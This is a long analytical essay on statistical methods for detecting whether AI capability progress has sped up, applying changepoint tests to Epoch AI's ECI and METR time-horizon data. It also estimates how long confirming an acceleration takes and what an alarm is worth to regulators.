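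*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the single sum with a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently developed much the same method.

The observer first chooses a hazard, the chance that a break follows any given observation. If breaks come about once in 20 models, the hazard is 0.05. When a new score arrives, the observer multiplies the probability of each run length by how likely the new score is given that run. The observer then assigns 95% of each product to a run one model longer and 5% to a run length of zero, in case a new run is about to start, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

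For the six residuals in the CUSUM example, this method gives a probability that a break has happened of about 28% after the fifth model and 60% after the sixth. These figures assume that the baseline is exact, that the average residual after a break could plausibly lie a couple of standard deviations in either direction, and that two breaks among six models are too unlikely to matter. The most likely starting point for a break is the third model, as with the CUSUM.

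A probability is easier to act on than a sum of 3.7, but it depends on the hazard, which is how often we expect a break. The same six residuals give a 42% probability of a break if we expect one in every 40 models, and 76% if we expect one in every 10. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on long series, including 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, where the data can soon outweigh a poor choice of hazard. A frontier series with 15 models is too short for that, so an honest observer would report the probability for several hazards.

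### Jumps, bends and curves

None of these methods is good at identifying the shape of a change early on. The next table shows how the CUSUM responds to a level shift, a slope change and a gradual curve, without noise and with the same allowance and threshold as before.

| Models since the change began | Level shift: residual (sum) | Slope change: residual (sum) | Gradual curve: residual (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
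| 1 | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.25 (0) | 0.05 (0) |
| 2 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (0) | 0.20 (0) |
| 3 | 1.00 (1.50) | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.45 (0) |
| 4 | 1.00 (2.00) | 1.00 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.30) |
| 5 | 1.00 (2.50) | 1.25 (1.50) | 1.25 (1.05) |
| 6 | 1.00 (3.00) | 1.50 (2.50) | 1.80 (2.35) |
| 7 | 1.00 (3.50) | 1.75 (3.75) | 2.45 (4.30) |

All three trigger the alarm at the seventh model. The residuals follow different patterns, but with real noise of one standard deviation on each residual, seven models would rarely be enough to tell the patterns apart.

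Adams and MacKay's basic version assumes that observations within a run vary around a fixed average, which suits a level shift. After a slope change, the residuals keep rising, and the method tends to report a series of small level shifts. An observer can avoid this by giving each run its own trend line, which the method allows, but each new run then needs more models before its line is reliable.

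The two-piece fit can represent a slope change exactly. It can also represent a level shift if the researcher includes a jump between the two lines. Without the jump, a level shift near the end of the series looks like a faster pace, because the second line has to climb steeply to reach the higher scores.

Another problem is that fitting two straight lines to a gradual curve produces a break at a date when nothing in particular happened. Suppose the pace of progress rises smoothly from 5 to 13 points a year over four years. The best pair of lines has slopes of 7 and 11 points a year and meets at year two, the midpoint. If the same smooth acceleration continues through year six, the best break moves to year three. A break date that keeps moving later as data arrive is therefore a sign of a gradual curve.

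When there are few AI models to compare, very different curves can fit the data about equally well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and projects a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential trend keeps rising. Because there were so few models, the paper checks the fit on the same data it used for fitting. That kind of check favours flexible curves and gives little evidence about which curve will still fit as new models are released.

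A single outlier can look like any of the three shapes. Suppose that the last four models came out three months apart, and that the newest scores 5 points too high because its developer trained it on questions similar to those in the test. That error makes a line fitted to the four scores steeper by 6 points a year, enough to double a pace of 6 points a year. A researcher could equally describe the high score as a jump or as the start of an upward curve.

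In the CUSUM, a single residual of 3.6 is enough to raise the alarm. Capping residuals at 2 prevents this because the alarm then requires at least three high scores, but a real and very large jump also takes longer to confirm. In the Bayesian example, a first residual of 3.6 would put the probability of a break at about 80%, and an ordinary score from the next model would bring it below a third. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to allow for outliers explicitly. For two-piece fits, the simplest safeguard is to drop each model in turn and check whether the break remains. Epoch AI does something similar when it ranks its curves, and describes the check as approximate, not a formal test.

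### Why AI scores are awkward data

AI models come out at irregular intervals, unlike factory parts, which an inspector can measure every hour. On the ECI, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by 2.0 points after 104 days, a pace of 7 points a year. OpenAI's o3 then beat Gemini by 2.4 points after 16 days, a pace of 55 points a year. These figures don't show that progress became eight times faster that April. Fitting scores against calendar dates, instead of comparing each model with the one before, removes most of the problem. Release timing also affects the CUSUM, because its delays are measured in models rather than months. If developers start releasing twice as often, an alarm can come in half the time even if the shift is the same size.

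Researchers usually keep only record-setting models, which biases the series toward models with lucky scores over equally good ones. The bias grows with the number of contenders. If luck has a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, the top score among two equally good models will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the top score among eight will be about 2.8 points too high. Going from two contenders to eight would thus add 1.7 points to the frontier, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace, even if no model improved.

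Epoch AI checks its results on four versions of the data. One includes only the models that set a record, and another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two are daily series built from the record scores, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a line between records, so that a burst of releases doesn't count for more than a quiet period.

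Treating each day in a daily series as a separate observation can make the evidence for a break look stronger than it is. Suppose a second line reduces the RSS by 15%. With 12 models, that improves the first term of BIC by 2.0, less than the added penalty of 5.0, so the single line has the better BIC. With 700 daily values, the improvement is 114 and the penalty is 13, so the break has a much better BIC, even though the evidence still comes from the same 12 models. Epoch AI partly guards against this by ranking its curves on how well they predict later scores and by removing whole blocks of days in its stability check.

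Models from one developer also tend to share strengths and training data, so their residuals are alike. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, 12 models provide about as much information on the average residual as 4 independent ones. Unless the CUSUM is adjusted for this correlation, its false alarm rate will be far higher than the published tables show. The observer can keep only one model per generation from each developer, or include the correlation in the simulations used to set the threshold.

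The same problem exists within the scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If repeated attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time, so repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. When comparing their statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian used 79 families of related tasks as the units for their error bars.

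They also found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If ability improved steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through the flat stretch and then seem to slow down, and a two-piece fit could report two breaks caused only by measuring progress in task time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the models' estimated abilities when this is a concern. Once rescaled, those abilities almost exactly match the horizons calculated with METR's simpler assumption of a straight-line relation between task time and difficulty, so METR's familiar graph may show ability more accurately than it shows the length of tasks models can complete.

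Finally, past scores can change whenever Epoch AI refits its index, and Ho and colleagues warn that scores from fits to different data are hard to compare. An alarm based on March's scores might disappear when someone repeats the test with April's. Holding the difficulties and slopes of the old benchmarks fixed, and using them to score new models, reduces this problem. Keeping a dated copy of each version also helps, because a fair trial of any alarm rule has to use the scores available at the time.

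### Alarm rules that people have proposed for AI

No published work seems to apply a formal sequential test, such as Page's or Adams and MacKay's, to the capability scores of frontier models. Ho and colleagues come closest. They fit two lines to frontier models, estimate the break date, and report an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds 2. This rule doesn't account for uncertainty in the two slopes, and it produced many false alarms in their simulations. They call the rule ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential tests.

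*Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes looking for "jolts", or bursts of superexponential growth, by estimating how fast the rate of progress changes. The method calls for benchmarks with five or more years of data, but few benchmarks last that long before they saturate. Estimating a change in a rate also magnifies any noise in the scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets strict limits on false alarms, but it warns about abilities that appear during a single training run, and it lists use on frontier models as not established.

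*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for regulators and auditors. The rule compares a company's newest frontier model with one released at least three months earlier and divides the gain by the time between them. The company crosses the threshold if this pace is at least five times its baseline. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it were updated with each new model, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the company might never cross the threshold.

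The rule has no error term, but its high threshold makes false alarms from noise unlikely. The threshold also makes the rule miss nearly all smaller accelerations. Anterola and colleagues calculate a baseline for Anthropic of about 16 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI. With that baseline, a model would have to gain some 20 points in three months to trigger the rule. A company that doubled its pace for years would never trigger it.

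## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, and growth in training compute doesn't explain it. On the two longest series of capability scores, the best models have improved between 1.4 and 2 times as fast since 2024 as they did before. The evidence for a jump when reasoning models arrived is stronger than the evidence for a lasting change of pace, mainly because the estimate of the earlier pace depends on a handful of early models with uncertain scores.

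### Two fits to much the same scores

Ho and colleagues applied their alarm rule to their own capability scores and found a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of these slopes is 1.95, just short of the 2 that their rule requires.

Epoch AI ran a similar analysis of the ECI in December 2025. The researchers added models from as far back as December 2021, bringing the total to 149, and kept the 17 that had set a record on release. They tried 5,000 dates for a bend between two joined lines and kept the one that fitted best. They also resampled the data at random many times and refitted the lines to see how much chance could have affected the results.

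| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The slopes that Ho and colleagues found convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, so the two analyses agree closely. But both combine benchmarks in the same way and use the same collection of scores, so their agreement adds little evidence.

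Taken alone, the ECI series gives moderate support for a break. Fitting two lines gives a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line. From those figures, we can calculate a test statistic of about 9.1 to compare with Andrews's thresholds. Epoch AI searched roughly the middle 80% of the series, for which the 5% threshold lies between 8.68 and 9.71, so the break is borderline significant at the 5% level.

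METR's time horizons provide a partly separate check. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to about four in 2024. In its December analysis, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, which it dated to October 2024.

The size of that change depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured the trend since 2023 on both its new task suite and the old one. The horizon doubled every 131 days on the new tasks and every 165 days on the old ones, although most of the models were the same. Changing the tasks therefore made recent progress look 26% faster, which is more than half the speed-up that Epoch AI found.

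### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI took a stricter approach and compared curves by how well they predicted later scores. The researchers used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

They fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, and another allowed one bend. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allowed a jump and a new slope. The other five curved upwards, ranging from one that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

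The test imitated real forecasting. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted every curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured each curve's typical error over the following six months. They then added the next score, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until the data ran out. They chose six months as the main horizon in advance, so they couldn't pick the one that gave the most striking result.

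Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on all three, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. The evidence against steady progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a sudden break, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

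The best-performing curve also relies on hindsight. Its two lines separate models by whether they use a technique whose importance became clear only after OpenAI released o1, so nobody could have drawn them in early 2024.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in recent reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

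Epoch AI has since updated the two ECI lines using scores from September 2026. The line for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models, and the line for models without reasoning is based on 10. They rise 14 and 6 points a year, the rates given in the first section. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

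### Why the fitted date comes before the first reasoning model

If reasoning models caused the change, the estimated date of April 2024 is five months too early. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% interval falls about three weeks before o1-preview came out.

Other fits have produced similar dates. One analyst fitted two joined lines to METR's frontier models a few thousand times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the estimated dates for the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% fell before mid-May. Korenblit fitted a Bayesian model to METR's data and also found a bend in early 2024. In a weighted combination of the bent trend and a straight one, the bent trend received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

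Part of the explanation is that a fit whose two lines must meet cannot represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's two separate lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the gap shrinks by about 7.8 points for each year back in time, so they cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. Requiring the lines to meet therefore tends to give a date well before September, even if nothing changed until then. Deleting models at random doesn't fix this, because nearly every reduced dataset still contains the same jump, so the stable dates show only that no single model determines the result.

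But progress also seems to have sped up among non-reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scores only 0.3 ECI points more than GPT-4, which came out eleven months earlier. GPT-4.5 came out a year after Claude 3 Opus and scores 11 points more than it.

A fit to METR's data supports the same conclusion. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the S-shaped curve for base models is steepest on 21 November 2024, so by that fit their progress was still speeding up for most of the year. The paper nonetheless attributes most of the improvement of the past two years to reasoning.

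Developers may already have been using better training methods in early 2024, some of which later went into reasoning models. It is also possible that nothing special happened that spring, and that other developers needed a year to catch up with GPT-4 because it was so far ahead of other models when it was released.

### How well do we know the old pace?

The figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models depends almost entirely on GPT-4, the only one of the ten models on that line from before February 2024. A line through the other nine rises by about 10.8 points a year, which would lower the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope from 2.2 to 1.3. The jump hardly changes, because the nine-model line passes through 132.4 in September 2024.

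GPT-4's score is uncertain too, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were 120.8, the pace for non-reasoning models would be 8.8 points a year instead of 6.4.

The December analysis goes back to 2021 to avoid relying on GPT-4 alone, but this adds only a few models. Of the 17 record-setting models, six came out before the fitted break, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. Few benchmarks from that time overlap with current ones, so the error bars are wide. GPT-3.5, for example, could score anywhere from 104 to 122, a range equal to about two years of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023 but reports that leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

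A slow year followed by a fast one can also look like a permanent change. The frontier gained about 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then less than one point by February 2024. If the slow year only reflected when companies happened to finish their models, part of the later speed-up was a return to the normal pace. Two more years of data make it less likely that this explains the whole speed-up, because the reasoning frontier has kept rising at 14 points a year through June 2026.

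### Did new benchmarks bend the trend?

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. So the finding is about fields that developers chose to improve, and a measure based on legal advice or essay writing might show a smaller speed-up or none.

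A more basic objection is that newer benchmarks exaggerate recent gains because their slopes are steeper. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) raises this possibility and looks for signs of it in each of Epoch AI's four measures.

WeirdML's trend shows no bend. It is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a changing mix of tests cannot bend its trend. The mathematics index contains one older benchmark, MATH Level 5, with a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. This difference is smaller than in the ECI, and the index's bend may be smaller too, though Lewis acknowledges that this pattern may not be real. In METR's suite, the trend in raw scores bends when models complete about a quarter of the tasks, roughly where the tasks change from one-step to longer ones.

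This pattern fits the objection, but it also fits a real acceleration in programming and mathematics. WeirdML is the only measure without a bend, and it differs from the others in several ways. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a broad benchmark that developers have trained for and whose questions stayed the same before and after 2024.

The objection is weaker against the jump, because models released at about the same time can be compared on the same tests. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best model without reasoning, six days before OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. Gemini scored 135.2 ECI points and o1 scored 142.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. A stretched scale could exaggerate o1's lead, and a mix of tests that suits reasoning models could add to it. But a change in benchmarks over time could not create that lead, although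 it could create the faster slope.

### Taking compute out

None of these figures makes any allowance for training compute. The correction uses the straight-line formula from the start. With k, the return to compute, at the central estimate of 0.168, and compute growing about fourfold a year, compute supplies

0.168 × ln(4) ≈ 0.23 capability units a year

Subtracting this from the slopes that Ho and colleagues found leaves 0.12 units a year before the break and 0.46 after it. If the remainder had stayed at 0.12, compute growth would have had to contribute 0.57 units a year to produce the later slope, so developers would have had to multiply compute by exp(0.57/0.168), or about 30, every year.

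Fourfold annual growth in training compute is at the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended four to five times a year, and Epoch's November 2026 dashboard gives five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. The next table uses fivefold growth and the range of k from the three Llama families.

| k | Supplied by compute (units a year) | Remainder before | Remainder after | Compute growth needed to explain the new pace |
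|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 83× a year |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 37× a year |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 27× a year |

The remainder is 0.34 units a year higher after the break in every row. As long as compute grows at the same rate before and after the break, the correction subtracts the same amount from both slopes, so an error in k cannot create or hide the change. The ratio of the new remainder to the old one is much less reliable. It ranges from 3 to 12 in this table because the old remainder is close to zero when k is high, so a claim that algorithmic progress became "five times faster" would depend mostly on the value chosen for k.

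Sampling error in the slopes doesn't remove the change either. Fivefold growth in compute accounts for about 6.4 ECI points a year when k is 0.168. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's 90% intervals leaves between −0.4 and 4.6 points a year before the break, and between 6.6 and 11.6 after it.

A change in the growth of compute could overturn the result. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which often don't produce the best models. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 146.9 on the ECI in July 2025, slightly less than o3 had scored in April. Epoch AI reported that most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute two and a half years later, which is growth of under 1.6 times a year.

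Compute growth slowed across OpenAI's main models. Epoch AI's data gives estimates of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, a growth rate of about 4.5 times a year. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ in August 2025, so growth after GPT-4 was only 1.6 times a year. The GPT-5 estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but even the top of that range implies growth of no more than 2.6 times a year. With these rates and a k of 0.168, compute accounted for about 0.25 units of improvement a year before the break and 0.08 after it, while the remainder rose from 0.10 to 0.61. By this estimate, the plain calculation understates the break, because scores rose faster while compute grew more slowly.

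This analysis is weakest for the year after GPT-4. Frontier compute may not have grown that year, just as scores didn't, and in that case compute explains less of the earlier pace. Epoch AI's compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are close to GPT-4's, but Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores, so using them here would be circular. In the extreme case, where compute added nothing before the break and grew fivefold a year after it, compute would explain 0.27 of the 0.34 units by which the pace rose. If compute instead grew by a factor of 1.6 a year after the break, it would explain only 0.08.

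If the speed-up in scores is real, most of it exceeds what training compute would predict, though better data and extra inference compute may explain part of that excess.

### When an observer could have known

The jump was visible by the end of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 points in June. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, the top score would have reached about 134 by 17 December, when the full o1 came out. Instead, o1 scored 142.7, more than eight points higher and a year ahead of the old pace. One high score could be a fluke, but o1-preview and o1-mini had already scored four to five points above the same trend line in September.

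The faster slope took longer to detect. A straight line through the first four record-setting reasoning models, ending with o3 in April 2025, rises by about 16 points a year, with a 95% interval of 3 to 28. Adding o3-pro and GPT-5 lowers the estimate to 14 and narrows the interval to 10 to 18. So by August 2025, eleven months after the first reasoning models, an observer could have ruled out the old rate of 8.3 points a year. But the observer could not have been confident that reasoning had changed the slope, because the interval still included 10.8 points a year, the rate at which models without reasoning had been improving since February 2024.

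An observer at the time would have known less than this reconstruction assumes. It uses scores from September 2026, treats the old pace as exactly known, and relies on an index that Ho and colleagues didn't publish until 2025.

People at the time were slower to recognize the speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's original March 2025 report said time horizons might have started doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported this. The post treats METR's January 2026 update as confirmation.

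Even then, not everyone was sure that progress had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the median guess only to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the recent pace was really faster. Epoch AI published its comparison of eight curves in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview and two years after the speedup date estimated from the joined lines.

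## How soon after it begins can a change be confirmed?

If AI progress sped up from 7 to 14 ECI points a year, an observer who knew the old trend exactly would need about eight months of new models to confirm it. Real observers have to estimate both the old trend and the date of the break, so they more often need one to two years. Ho and colleagues describe a test that detects a doubling within three months in simulations, but it also gives a false alarm in more than a third of simulations with no change.

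### The simplest case

Suppose an observer knows the old trend and the date of the break, and that the slope then rises by δ points a year. A model released t years after the break will, on average, score δ × t points above the old trend. Later models are therefore stronger evidence than earlier ones, and the best estimate of the extra pace gives them more weight:

estimated extra pace = sum of (t × residual) / sum of t²

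If each residual has noise with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of this estimate is σ / √(sum of t²). With one release every d years, the sum of t² comes to about wait³ / (3d), where the wait is the time since the break. The observer can confirm the change once δ is z standard errors above zero, and solving for the wait gives

wait = cube root of (3 × σ² × d × z² / δ²)

The number z is about 2.5, the sum of 1.64 standard errors for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

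Noise of 2 ECI points is realistic. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 if the interval covers 90%. With that noise, a release every two months and 7 extra points a year, the formula gives 0.63 years, or just under eight months. Counting releases one at a time gives the same answer, because the chance of detecting the change is about 70% after the third new model and 94% after the fourth, which is released at eight months.

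Because of the cube root, the wait changes less than proportionally with the noise, the extra pace and the number of releases. Doubling the noise or halving the extra pace lengthens the wait from eight months to a year, while doubling the number of releases shortens it only to six months. For a level shift, the number of releases needed is z²σ² divided by the square of the jump, so two releases are enough to confirm a jump of 4 points.

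Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived the same cube-root law for machines that wear out gradually, such as aircraft engines. They also explain that an observer should subtract the old trend from the scores instead of using the gain from each model to the next, because taking differences doubles the variance of the noise. In the example, the change adds only 1.2 points to each step between models, while the noise in each step is 2.8 points.

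The formula also works for METR's time horizons, measured in doublings instead of points. METR (2026) notes that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. If the horizon began doubling every four months instead of every seven, an observer who knew the old trend would need a little over nine months to confirm the change. But the error bars for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If every new model's horizon were that uncertain, confirmation would take about 14 months. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because METR gives all models similar tasks, which makes comparisons between models more precise than the separate error bars suggest.

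### An uncertain past

An observer who has to estimate the old trend may mistake an error in its slope for a change of pace. That error does not average out as new models arrive. If the fitted slope is 2 points a year too low, models that are still on the old trend will be 2 points above the fitted line after one year and 4 points above it after two, the same pattern a small acceleration would produce.

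In the example, 12 earlier models spread over two years give the old slope a standard error of about 1 point a year. With only six models from a single year, the standard error is nearly 3 points a year, which is large compared with a change of 7. The table shows how this affects the wait, measured as the number of new releases needed for at least an 80% chance of detection. The noise and release rate are the same as before, and the two lines must meet.

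| What the observer has | New releases needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exact old trend, known break date | 4 | 8 months |
| 12 earlier models, known break date | 6 | 12 months |
| 6 earlier models, known break date | 12 | 24 months |
| 12 earlier models, unknown break date | 9 | 18 months |

The third row helps explain why Epoch AI was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from WeirdML's short, straight trend. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) found the same effect in simulations of a different kind of break, a shift in the average. Its tests detected a change faster when it came after 100 observations than when it came after 25, because more data was available to establish what was normal.

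The last row uses Andrews's threshold for a search over the middle 70% of the series. That threshold, 8.68, corresponds to 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.64. Some of that increase comes from testing for slowdowns as well as accelerations, rather than from the search. An observer interested only in acceleration could use a slightly lower threshold and confirm a change perhaps a release or two sooner.

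Even after a test has confirmed a change of slope, the date of the change remains uncertain. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that the test statistic for a slope change varies very smoothly from one candidate date to the next, so its peak is hard to locate.

Gradual changes take even longer to confirm. In an example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two standard methods reported a gradual transition considerably later than a method designed to find where it began. If a new technique spreads through the industry over a year, a standard test will probably not detect the change until well after the first company adopts the technique.

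### How Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in three months

Ho and colleagues tested their alarm rule on simulated data, so they knew when the acceleration began. In a typical run, they generated 600 models over ten years, with capability rising at about the historical pace until 2027 and faster after that. They added noise of 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone and fitted two lines to the frontier models.

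At this baseline noise level, when every model sped up, the rule detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times that level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The cube-root formula predicts a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, because the wait is proportional to σ^(2/3). The rule detected the change 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

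Ho and colleagues found that the size of the acceleration made only a slight difference to the wait. The formula predicts a larger effect, because going from a twofold to an eightfold speed-up multiplies the extra pace by seven, which should make the wait about 3.7 times shorter. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the wait was already so short that hardly any new frontier models had come out. Another may be the threshold of 2 that the rule applies to real scores. If the true slope ratio is exactly 2, the estimate will settle close to 2 as data accumulate and exceed it only about half the time. An early alarm then depends heavily on a lucky high score soon after the break, when the new slope is based on very few models.

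Lucky high scores also occur when there is no break. In simulations without acceleration, the rule raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Their summary for general readers calls the detection reliable and repeats the two-to-three-month figure, but omits the false alarms.

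Much of the difference from the eight-month wait in the simplest case comes from tolerating this many false alarms. A 38% false alarm rate lowers the alarm threshold from 1.64 standard errors to 0.3. With the same 80% chance of detection, z falls from 2.5 to 1.15 and the wait falls to about four and a half months.

A change is also easier to detect in the simulated data. The noise is 1.2 points instead of 2, and a doubling adds about 13 ECI points a year instead of 7. With those numbers, the formula gives a shorter wait of about two months, even before allowing for the larger number of models (60 a year, though only the record-setting ones enter the final fit). The comparison is rough because estimating capabilities from benchmark scores adds noise that the formula ignores, but the two results do not conflict.

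### What an alarm is worth

A test with a 38% false alarm rate can still be useful, but one alarm isn't enough to conclude that progress has sped up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has sped up in a given period, and that the test detects 90% of real accelerations. Out of 100 periods, 10 contain an acceleration, and 9 of those trigger the alarm. Of the 90 periods without one, about 34 also trigger it. So 9 of the 43 alarms are real, or about 21%.

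The result depends on both assumptions and on the false alarm rate:

| Chance of a break beforehand | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 10% | 14% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% |

A negative result from the same test is more informative than a positive one. If the test detects no change, the chance of an acceleration falls from 10% to less than 2%, assuming enough time has passed for the test to catch 90% of real changes. In the first few weeks after a change begins, the test catches a smaller share.

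A second alarm from independent data would raise the 21% to about 38%. A second alarm from the same test after one more release would raise it much less. Alarms from both the ECI and METR's time horizons would bring it closer to 38%.

### Choosing how long to wait

In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a CUSUM took 60 observations to detect a small rise in the average that began after observation 500. Halving its threshold would have made it react faster, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

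Testing after every release also raises the risk of a false alarm. With six releases a year, a test at the 5% significance level after each one could produce at least one false alarm in as many as 26% of years. Keeping the yearly rate at 5% requires a significance level of about 0.9% for each test. In the simplest case, that lengthens the wait to confirm a change from just under eight months to nine.

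A yearly false-alarm rate is an awkward measure for monitoring that continues indefinitely. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the date of the change is fixed but unknown. Statisticians instead use the average time until the first false alarm, calculated as if no change ever occurs.

Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Xie and colleagues show that the threshold of a CUSUM has to grow only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For a slope change, the delay then grows with the cube root of the threshold. In the example, an observer who accepts one false alarm in 20 releases, or about one every three years, can expect to detect the change after about seven and a half months. Reducing false alarms to one in 200 releases adds only about seven weeks. But a higher threshold protects only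 against random noise. If the estimate of the old slope is wrong, raising the threshold just postpones the false alarm.

How strict to be depends on what the observer will do after an alarm. Acting is worthwhile when

chance that the break is real > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed break)

If missing a real break would be nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, the observer should act whenever the chance of a real break exceeds 10%. An alarm that is 21% likely to be real would justify a minor response, such as testing the new models again or asking their developers for an explanation. It would not justify halting a training run if a needless halt did as much harm as a missed break, since that would require a chance above 50%. A regulator could therefore use two thresholds on the same series, with a low one for starting an inquiry and a high one for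 actions that are hard to reverse.

The time needed also depends on whether the observer wants to confirm any speedup or one of a particular size. Anthropic's policy, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, where automation is a plausible cause. If the pace had exactly doubled, it would be almost impossible to confirm that it had at least doubled with the usual 5% false alarm rate. Confirming that it had risen by at least half would be possible, but would take about a year in the simplest case, compared with eight months to confirm any speedup, because only half of the extra pace would count as evidence. Anthropic's wording avoids part of the problem because it also covers progress that the company expects but has not yet observed.

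### Delays that no test removes

All of these waits begin when new models' scores start to pull away from the old trend. The idea behind the change is older, because researchers first have to develop it and train a model with it, the company has to test and release that model, and outsiders have to evaluate it. METR calls acceleration in capability scores "intrinsically a lagging metric", because observers can see a capability only once a model has it.

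If each model takes six months to go from a new method to a published score, the whole series runs six months late. A test that would otherwise take eight months to confirm a change then takes 14, and a better test can shorten only the eight months.

A change in the lag between training and release can also create a false trend. Suppose companies used to release their best models three months after training them, and over a year they lengthen this to six months. The public frontier will show only nine months of progress that year. This would hide a real acceleration of a third. If companies shortened the lag instead, outsiders would see an acceleration that had not happened in the laboratory.

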